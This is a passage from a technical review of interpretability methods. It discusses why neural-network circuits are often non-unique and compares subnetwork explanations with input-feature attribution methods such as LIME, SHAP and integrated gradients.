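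Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, and the chains with larger margins also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Changing either of these disjoint subsets is enough to lose the correct answer, so the answer depends on both. If they were backups for each other, the model would still answer correctly after one was changed, because the other would supply the answer. Finding several subsets that can each be changed to break the answer therefore does not show that the model has several ways to produce it.

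The second study also included content-matched controls. The effects below are medians, as a fraction of the original margin, so a value above 1 means a flip:

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from the chain's own first step | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Patch from another chain's two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Use the same neurons on a different chain | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

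The last row is good evidence of specificity, because patching neurons chosen for the Lion King chain has little effect on a chain about the Eiffel Tower, even when the values come from that chain's own first step. The second row is weaker evidence. Values from an unrelated question have about half the effect of values from the matching first step, so much of the effect probably comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba". Patching from the first step does both, typically lowering the score for the correct answer by 3.7 and raising the score for the intermediate answer by 4.1.

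The study is small, with at most 11 chains per model and one random group per chain. The selection method also favors neurons that have an effect on their own, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz recommends that anyone who demonstrates the effect of a neuron group also report a content-matched control, the sizes of the subsets that produce the effect, and the original margin.

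### Two units that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simpler network in which several subnetworks can each produce the right answer. Its one input, X, is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X.

The possible subnetworks are A alone, B alone, both and neither. Anything outside the subnetwork is set to zero:

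| | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 | Y when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Y when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs (the first two columns), A alone, B alone and the pair all match the full network. Preferring the smallest subnetwork rules out the pair but leaves a tie between A and B. No other rule that treats the two units alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. A search that removes one unit at a time keeps whichever unit it tests last. If each unit were removed with the other still in place, neither would seem to matter, as with the six neurons for "an", although the output fails when both are removed.

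Forcing single units to particular values shows which subnetwork is correct. When X is 0 and A is forced to 1, the full network outputs 1 but the subnetwork with only B outputs 0, so that subnetwork is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the subnetwork with only A in the same way. Only the subnetwork with both A and B matches the full network in every column.

The unique answer is the larger subnetwork, which conflicts with the aim of conciseness. On ordinary inputs, a subnetwork only has to produce the right output, and one unit can do that. The extra tests with forced values also require it to include every unit that can affect the output. Either of two redundant dog units is enough for a compact dog detector, but stopping the network from recognizing dogs requires finding both.

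In this network, the interventions that will distinguish the candidates are obvious. In a large network, two units may duplicate each other only on some inputs, and finding interventions that reveal this is an open problem.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or". They then tested every possible circuit with all other units and connections removed.

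Eighty-five of these circuits were perfectly accurate. For each one, Méloux and colleagues also looked for interpretations of its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a logical formula and looking for units that could carry out its steps. A match counted only if changing the units had the same effect as changing the corresponding steps of the formula. They tried two formulas for "exclusive or" and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including matches for both formulas, so many explanations passed even a test based on interventions.

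As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the effect leveled off after four gates.

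The counts may include circuits that differ only by an unnecessary connection, because Méloux and colleagues didn't require circuits to be minimal. However, they report that preferring the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation. Many circuits will also succeed because the task has only four basic input pairs.

One larger test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. An exhaustive search of its last few layers, which have three units each, found 3,209 valid circuits.

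Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not always matter. If the goal is to predict or control a network's behavior, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough. Uniqueness does matter when someone claims that a subnetwork is *the* way the network recognizes dogs.

### Nearly separate circuits in a language model

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, an early language model. In their main task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to prefer "Mary" to "John". Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, not of single hidden units.

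Training a mask found one circuit, and training a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections found another. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and both scored 100%. They shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

The circuits are less independent than this suggests. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing would give. This may be because the 96 shared connections are especially important, or because the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

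Further results support the first explanation. Across 20 runs with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone scored over 90%. Three of them, which lead from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, scored 86.7% alone. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, the average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded all three from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

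They nevertheless argue that no single connection is essential. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cuts it to about 31%. After splitting the task by the order of the names, they also found good circuits that contain none of the three. The evidence supports the existence of many circuits for the task, but searches on the whole task repeatedly find circuits that share a small set of connections.

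### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two circuits with different connections could carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by varying how common the input words were, while keeping the task and the search method the same. Each input was a series of random words followed by a repeat of the first five, and the model had to predict the sixth. They tested five Pythia models on four ranges of word frequency and a mixed set, with three samples of each.

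Circuits for different frequency ranges had average Jaccard indexes between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from different samples of the same range overlapped only slightly more, by 0.013 to 0.032, so the differences between ranges are not good evidence that the models have separate circuits for rare and common words.

The circuits were also largely interchangeable in use:

- Connections found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
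- In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five input sets recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.
- In the same models, replacing the internal state for a rare-word input with the one for a common-word input, or the reverse, made the model give the other input's answer at least 94% of the time.

A small advantage on the circuit's own frequency range was statistically significant with resampling but mostly disappeared with zero ablation. The zero-ablation result isn't decisive, because that method left the three largest models near chance.

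Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms, since otherwise finding interchangeable circuits would mean little. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying a word from the input or recalling a memorized answer, with the first token indicating which to use. Direct ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This design would also suit tests of concept-specific subnetworks, because it compares each subnetwork's effect on its own concept with its effect on another.

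Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by varying the analysis. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in compatible ways. Mahale analyzed GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" task using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, including the scoring method, the type of ablation, the replacement inputs and the size threshold.

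Of these combinations, 7,561 produced an acceptable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short description of its size and the layers it mainly used. The descriptions differed in 73.2% of all pairs of circuits. The most common description, given to 41.1% of circuits, was "large, in the early layers", and the next, given to 28.5%, was "small, in the late layers". The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

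Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only their layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Among random circuits of the same sizes, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the search results are only somewhat more consistent than chance.

Mahale also argues that these circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, and after correction for chance the agreement was almost zero (a kappa of 0.015). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections and were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Two circuits that can't do the task will disagree at random. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and their few errors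 fell on different examples, but that could happen even if they shared a mechanism.

Many of these weak circuits probably entered the study because of Mahale's selection criteria. About half qualified through "comprehensiveness", which measures the effect of removing a circuit and doesn't require it to work alone.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and sample of inputs | Analysis settings |
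| What stayed the same | Search method | Model and task |
| Quality of the circuits | Good in all but the smallest model | From chance level to 95% accuracy |
| Main comparison | Whether circuits work on each other's inputs | Whether circuits lead to the same description |
| Result | They mostly do | They mostly do not |

The two results are compatible. Circuits that work well and were found with the same search method can perform the same computation through different connections. Analysts who use different methods can still reach contradictory descriptions, such as "early layers" and "late layers", even if the model has only one mechanism. Mahale's result is therefore a strong reason to be cautious about such descriptions, but it doesn't show that the model has many mechanisms.

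Both studies treat each MLP as a single component, so neither shows how much the choice of hidden units would vary. Zhang's class masks, which do select hidden units, varied considerably between runs.

A practical response is to repeat the search and keep the parts that most runs select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. It works when the runs share a core set of parts, but not when they choose between equal alternatives. In the OR network, if half the runs return A and half return B, neither unit appears in a majority, and the combined subnetwork is empty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the alternatives in such cases, which here means saying that either unit is sufficient.

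## Comparison with input-feature attribution

A user who wants to know why a network labeled a picture "dog" can score the pixels instead of searching for hidden units. In *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, Khakzar (2023) calls this approach, input-feature attribution, arguably the predominant way to explain neural networks. Livanos and Davidson present their backbones partly as a remedy for its weaknesses.

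### How attribution methods score features

LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for example by blanking out parts of a picture. It runs the network on each copy and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the features' scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the cost of a shared project among the participants. The calculation starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders. The pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be switched in 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, so the popular method SHAP approximates the values.

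Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the features from the baseline x′ to the input x at the same rate and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Integrated gradients averages gradients, so it avoids the zero scores that plain gradients give once the output has leveled off. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but integrated gradients gives x a score of 1. The calculation usually takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

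Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, meaning that their scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), but they can divide this total differently. For the function min(x1, x2) and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients credits only x1, while Shapley values credit each input with 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to this argument, and gives four sets of axioms that each identify the method uniquely.

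### Both inputs on

One example is the concept "both inputs on" in the "exclusive or" network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. The baseline has both inputs off.

On the path from the baseline to the input, x1 and x2 both equal t. While t is below 1/2, only h1 is active and y = 2t. After that, h2 is active too and y = 2 − 2t. The gradient for each input is therefore +1 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second half, so both inputs get a score of 0.

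Other methods and baselines give different scores:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, from both off | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, from both off | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, from only x1 on | 0 | −1 |
| LIME | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Plain gradient | −1 | −1 |

(The LIME scores assume a weight of 1 for the original input, 1/2 for each input that differs in one feature, and 1/4 for both off.)

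Both inputs matter, since switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1, yet both get an attribution of 0. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference in output between the two ends of the path, which is 0 here. The two inputs play identical roles, so a method that treats them alike has to give both 0.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) describes how to apply integrated gradients to an intermediate layer. Along the same path, this gives the contributions already worked out for the hidden units, +2 for h1 and −2 for h2. These also add up to 0, but they show that two large effects cancel. They also distinguish "both on" from "both off", where every contribution is 0.

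This example favors hidden units because the network happens to have one, h2, that is active only on the concept. Input attribution can also give a more informative answer. If the baseline is the contrast case with only x1 on, integrated gradients correctly attributes the output turning off to x2. Some attribution methods also score combinations of features. On the four possible inputs, y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, so such a method could give each input +1 and the pair −2, which recovers the role of h2 without using the hidden units.

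Hidden contributions can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose we instead replace h1 in the example with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 1/2. The network computes the same function as before, so the input scores stay the same, but the hidden contributions are now +1, +1 and −2. Sundararajan and colleagues require input scores to be the same for any two networks that compute the same function, so that the scores don't depend on unimportant details. Those details do matter to someone who wants to repair or edit a particular network.

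### What each kind of explanation requires and provides

| | Input-feature attribution | Concept-specific subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which features account for this prediction? | Which hidden units serve this concept? |
| Scope | One prediction, unless the user combines several | A group of inputs |
| The user supplies | An input, an output and usually a baseline | Examples and, for specificity, a contrast set |
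| Access needed | Outputs for LIME, gradients for integrated gradients | Activations, and usually weights or gradients |
| Cost | Up to a few hundred gradient evaluations per input for integrated gradients | From under a second to a day or more per search |
| Result | A score for each feature, often shown as a heat map | A list of units, sometimes with connections |
| Usual test | Remove the highest-scoring features | Remove the units, or keep only them |

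A heat map over a photograph is easier to read than a list of unit numbers, but it shows only where the important pixels are. A bright patch on a dog's head could mean that the network detected an ear, a texture or a color.

Attribution scores can be hard to use even when there are few features. *CoAX* (2026) studied how 20 undergraduates reasoned about a model's predictions from five features. Without explanations, participants focused on only some of the five. Those who saw attribution scores shared one common strategy, while those who saw importance scores used three. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the wider evidence on whether explanations help users is mixed. A typical class circuit in Zhang's vision transformer has about 11,000 nodes, so it would be much harder to use without further analysis.

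The usual tests of input-feature attributions and extracted subnetworks have similar weaknesses. Removing pixels can produce an image unlike anything in the training data, so the class score may fall simply because the image is strange. Setting hidden units to zero can cause the same problem. The baseline in attribution also plays much the same role as the replacement value in ablation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices, including the choice of baseline.

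### Livanos and Davidson's case against input explanations

Livanos and Davidson give three reasons to explain a network through its hidden units. The first is that input explanations may be useless when people can't interpret the inputs, as with embeddings and audio spectrograms. For example, a user would learn very little from a high score for one number in the face classifier's FaceNet embedding.

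Attribution can continue past the embedding to the original data. FaceNet is itself a neural network, so anyone with access to it can continue the gradient calculation back to the photograph. A spectrogram shows time on one axis and frequency on the other, so a person could play back the part of a recording that scored highest. Chormai and colleagues also discuss "virtual layers", which convert a signal into frequencies and back so that an attribution method can score the frequencies. The argument against input-feature attribution is stronger when the user has only the embeddings, or when the original data are just as hard to read.

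Their next objection is that most explanations cover a single input and don't guarantee that the network will treat future inputs the same way. Backbones have an advantage here for a user who starts with a concept, but a user can also combine attributions from many inputs, as *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) does. Bassan and colleagues study sets of features that are sufficient for every input. Combining scores works best when a feature always means the same thing, such as "income" in a table. A dog's ear can be anywhere in a photograph, so averaging pixel scores over many dogs may produce only a blur. A backbone comes from a sample of examples, so it doesn't guarantee how the network will treat new inputs either.

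Livanos and Davidson's remaining argument is that the input space is a poor basis for explanation because adversarial inputs, which have imperceptible changes, can alter a network's prediction. But in an ordinary feed-forward network, the input affects the output only through the hidden units, so the prediction can't change unless their activations change. Altering one picture later changes neither a backbone that has already been extracted nor an average of attributions already computed over a thousand pictures.

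An attribution that changes along with the prediction may also be correct. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing robustness tests for largely ignoring differences in the network's outputs, which can make a weakness of the network look like a weakness of the attribution method. A more serious problem is that an attacker can manipulate the explanation itself. Hidden layers may help with this. Chormai and colleagues used relevant directions in a hidden layer to separate the original explanation from the part the manipulation had added.

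Finally, someone still has to interpret the subnetwork, and this often means returning to the inputs, as Livanos and Davidson did when they generated images for their digit backbones. They criticize input-based explanations by citing the finding that very different images can produce similar activations, but this criticism applies equally to the images they generated.

The paper reports no experiment comparing backbones with an attribution method. The birdsong corrections are good evidence that backbones are useful, but they don't show that a program given attribution scores would have caught fewer mistakes.

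### How reliable attributions are

Better evidence against input attribution comes from tests of the methods themselves. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two tests for heat maps, which they call saliency maps:

- Replace the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards. The map should change.
- Train another network on randomly shuffled labels. Its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

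Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back to the pixels, failed. Its maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights, integrated gradients still produced maps that looked like the original picture, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The scores therefore depended on the trained weights, but a person looking at the maps could easily miss this.

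*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the first test depends on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed a modified version of the test. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions reveal what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none of the training pictures in the third. Networks from the first condition used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where it no longer indicated the class.

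A good attribution method should therefore have scored the watermark much higher in those networks. But all five methods highlighted it in every condition. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained over 45% of the variation in the watermarked area's relative importance, while the training condition explained at most 3%.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses heat maps to check whether a network relies on the wrong feature. There are two reasons for caution, though. Clark and colleagues used absolute scores, which discard the signs that affected the result of the randomization test. Watermarks can also affect networks that never saw them in training. The AUROC of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had watermarks, so a high score for the watermark was not always wrong.

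### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that no complete and linear method can guarantee a better answer than random guessing about how the output would respond to a change in one feature near a particular input. (Linear here means that when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.) The theorem applies if the model could be any of a sufficiently rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. It covers SHAP and integrated gradients.

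A case with one feature and a baseline of 0 shows the idea behind the proof. Completeness forces the feature's score to be f(x) − f(0). Two functions can both go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, with one rising steadily and the other climbing to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falling. At x = 1 the score is 1 for both functions, although increasing x slightly raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. Because the score depends on the distant baseline, it can't determine how small changes in x affect the output.

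The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues examined networks trained on eight standard datasets. They tested whether the attributions could identify the direction in which to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it. In the two-unit network, this means switching off one input and observing that the output becomes 1.

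Complete and linear contributions from an early hidden layer to the output can mislead in the same way as the input-feature attributions covered by the theorem. If the output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, as in the two-unit network, the contributions of those units are exact. In other cases, ablation is the safer test.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. For example, if a lender's data contain two strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, one trained model may rely mostly on income and the next on the ratio. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over many trained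 models and reporting a tie when the data can't separate two features.

This result limits claims about models in general, but a faithful ranking is still possible for a single trained network. Retraining is a greater problem for subnetworks than for input features, because "income" is the same feature in every model, while unit 150 in one network has no particular relation to unit 150 in another.

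*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on tabular data and found that none was best in all conditions. Attribution to hidden features can also be unreliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to sparse-autoencoder features, using 100 pairs of inputs that differed by a small edit. SHAP identified the affected features fairly well when the edit inserted something (AUROC 0.79) but was near chance when the edit removed something (0.52).

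### Direct comparisons

Few experiments measure both kinds of explanation in the same network. Zhang's IMPACT tests include one, which compared a pruned vision transformer with one given the same further training but no pruning. Across 100 classes, changes in circuit size showed no clear relation to changes in heat-map quality. The correlations were at most 0.15 in absolute value, too weak to distinguish from zero. If pruning made a class's decision simpler, both its circuit and its heat maps might have been expected to improve.

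Circuits and heat maps for a class can still be consistent with each other. The circuit measure counts nodes and the heat-map measure tests whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction, so a large circuit could respond to exactly those pixels.

The same study shows that a faster drop in confidence when highlighted pixels are deleted, which normally indicates a better heat map, can mislead. After pruning, the network's confidence fell faster whether Zhang deleted the highlighted pixels first or deleted pixels in random order. The maps' advantage over random deletion shrank from 0.18 in the original network to 0.01 after 90% pruning, so the pruned network had become more fragile and its maps had not improved.

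Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found a case in which pruning improved a network's heat maps but made its hidden concepts less coherent. They pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of photographs and tracked its heat maps and its concepts, which were patterns of activation extracted by another program rather than single units. With 70% of the weights removed, accuracy was almost unchanged and the integrated-gradients maps were better at picking out pixels the network needed, but most of the concepts for "parachute" had become mixtures of unrelated things, such as textures and text. With 10% to 20% removed, the concepts had stayed coherent. The evidence about concepts is limited, since Suwal and colleagues judged them by eye and for one class, but it suggests that a network can produce good heat maps even when its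 internal representation is confusing.

### Attribution through hidden concepts

A user can combine attribution to hidden units with attribution to pixels. Several methods divide the output among hidden concepts and then divide each concept's share among the pixels. Khakzar, for example, used critical pathways through a network to produce input attributions.

Chormai and colleagues split the usual heat map using their groups of directions in a hidden layer. For a "basketball" picture, this gives four maps, one for each group. Under reasonable assumptions, the four maps add up to the original, so each pixel's score is divided among the groups.

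To test the maps, they removed small patches of a picture in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score fell. A lower number means a faster fall:

| Heat maps for VGG16 | Score |
|---|---|
| One ordinary map | 5.97 |
| Four maps from random groups of directions | 4.07 |
| Four maps from groups of channels that match labeled concepts | 3.36 |
| Four maps from the relevant directions | 2.81 |

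Comparing four maps with the ordinary map is unfair because four maps can remove up to four times as many patches at each step. Even random groups beat the ordinary map for this reason. The chosen directions' advantage over random groups and whole channels is better evidence that they matter.

Another test kept only one direction or channel from the layer and made a heat map from it. The score was 5.36 for the most relevant direction, 7.67 for the most relevant channel and 9.28 for a random direction. Lower scores are better, so a single direction retained much more of what the network used than a single channel did. This gives the user a clearer picture of the concept but still doesn't provide a short list of units.

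Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built a network in which each class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. These sums are exact because each layer acts, for any given input, as a linear function with no constant term. A sparse autoencoder inside the network turns the activations into concept features, and the later layers can use only those features. This design reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

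In one example, the network labeled a basketball picture "volleyball". The ordinary heat map didn't explain the mistake. The concept contributions showed that features for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs raised the scores of both classes, while two other features each supported only one class. A user studying this type of error could repeat the analysis on many such pictures and look for recurring features.

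Even when concept scores sum exactly, a concept's score may not predict the effect of deleting that concept, as the zeros in the two-unit network show. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also deleted concepts in order of their contributions, and the class score fell faster than when they used earlier measures of importance. In one layer, deleting a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy because a small set contributed to every decision. Like the shared core of Zhang's circuits, these concepts are important but not specific to any class.

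In one study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than the channels of a similar network. Showing which pixels activated a concept raised the ratings by about half a point out of five for concepts in early layers. The controlled comparison focused on concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without this help, and some of those scores would probably have risen by chance. The volunteers rated how meaningful the concepts looked, which doesn't test whether they could predict the network's behavior.

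FaCT's explanations require a network designed to provide them, so someone who already has a trained classifier would have to replace it, and the replacement might not make the same mistakes. Chormai and colleagues' method works on existing networks, but it finds directions that matter for a class without requiring them to be inactive on other classes. A user who wants to know what distinguishes dogs mistaken for cats from correctly classified dogs would still have to compare the two groups.
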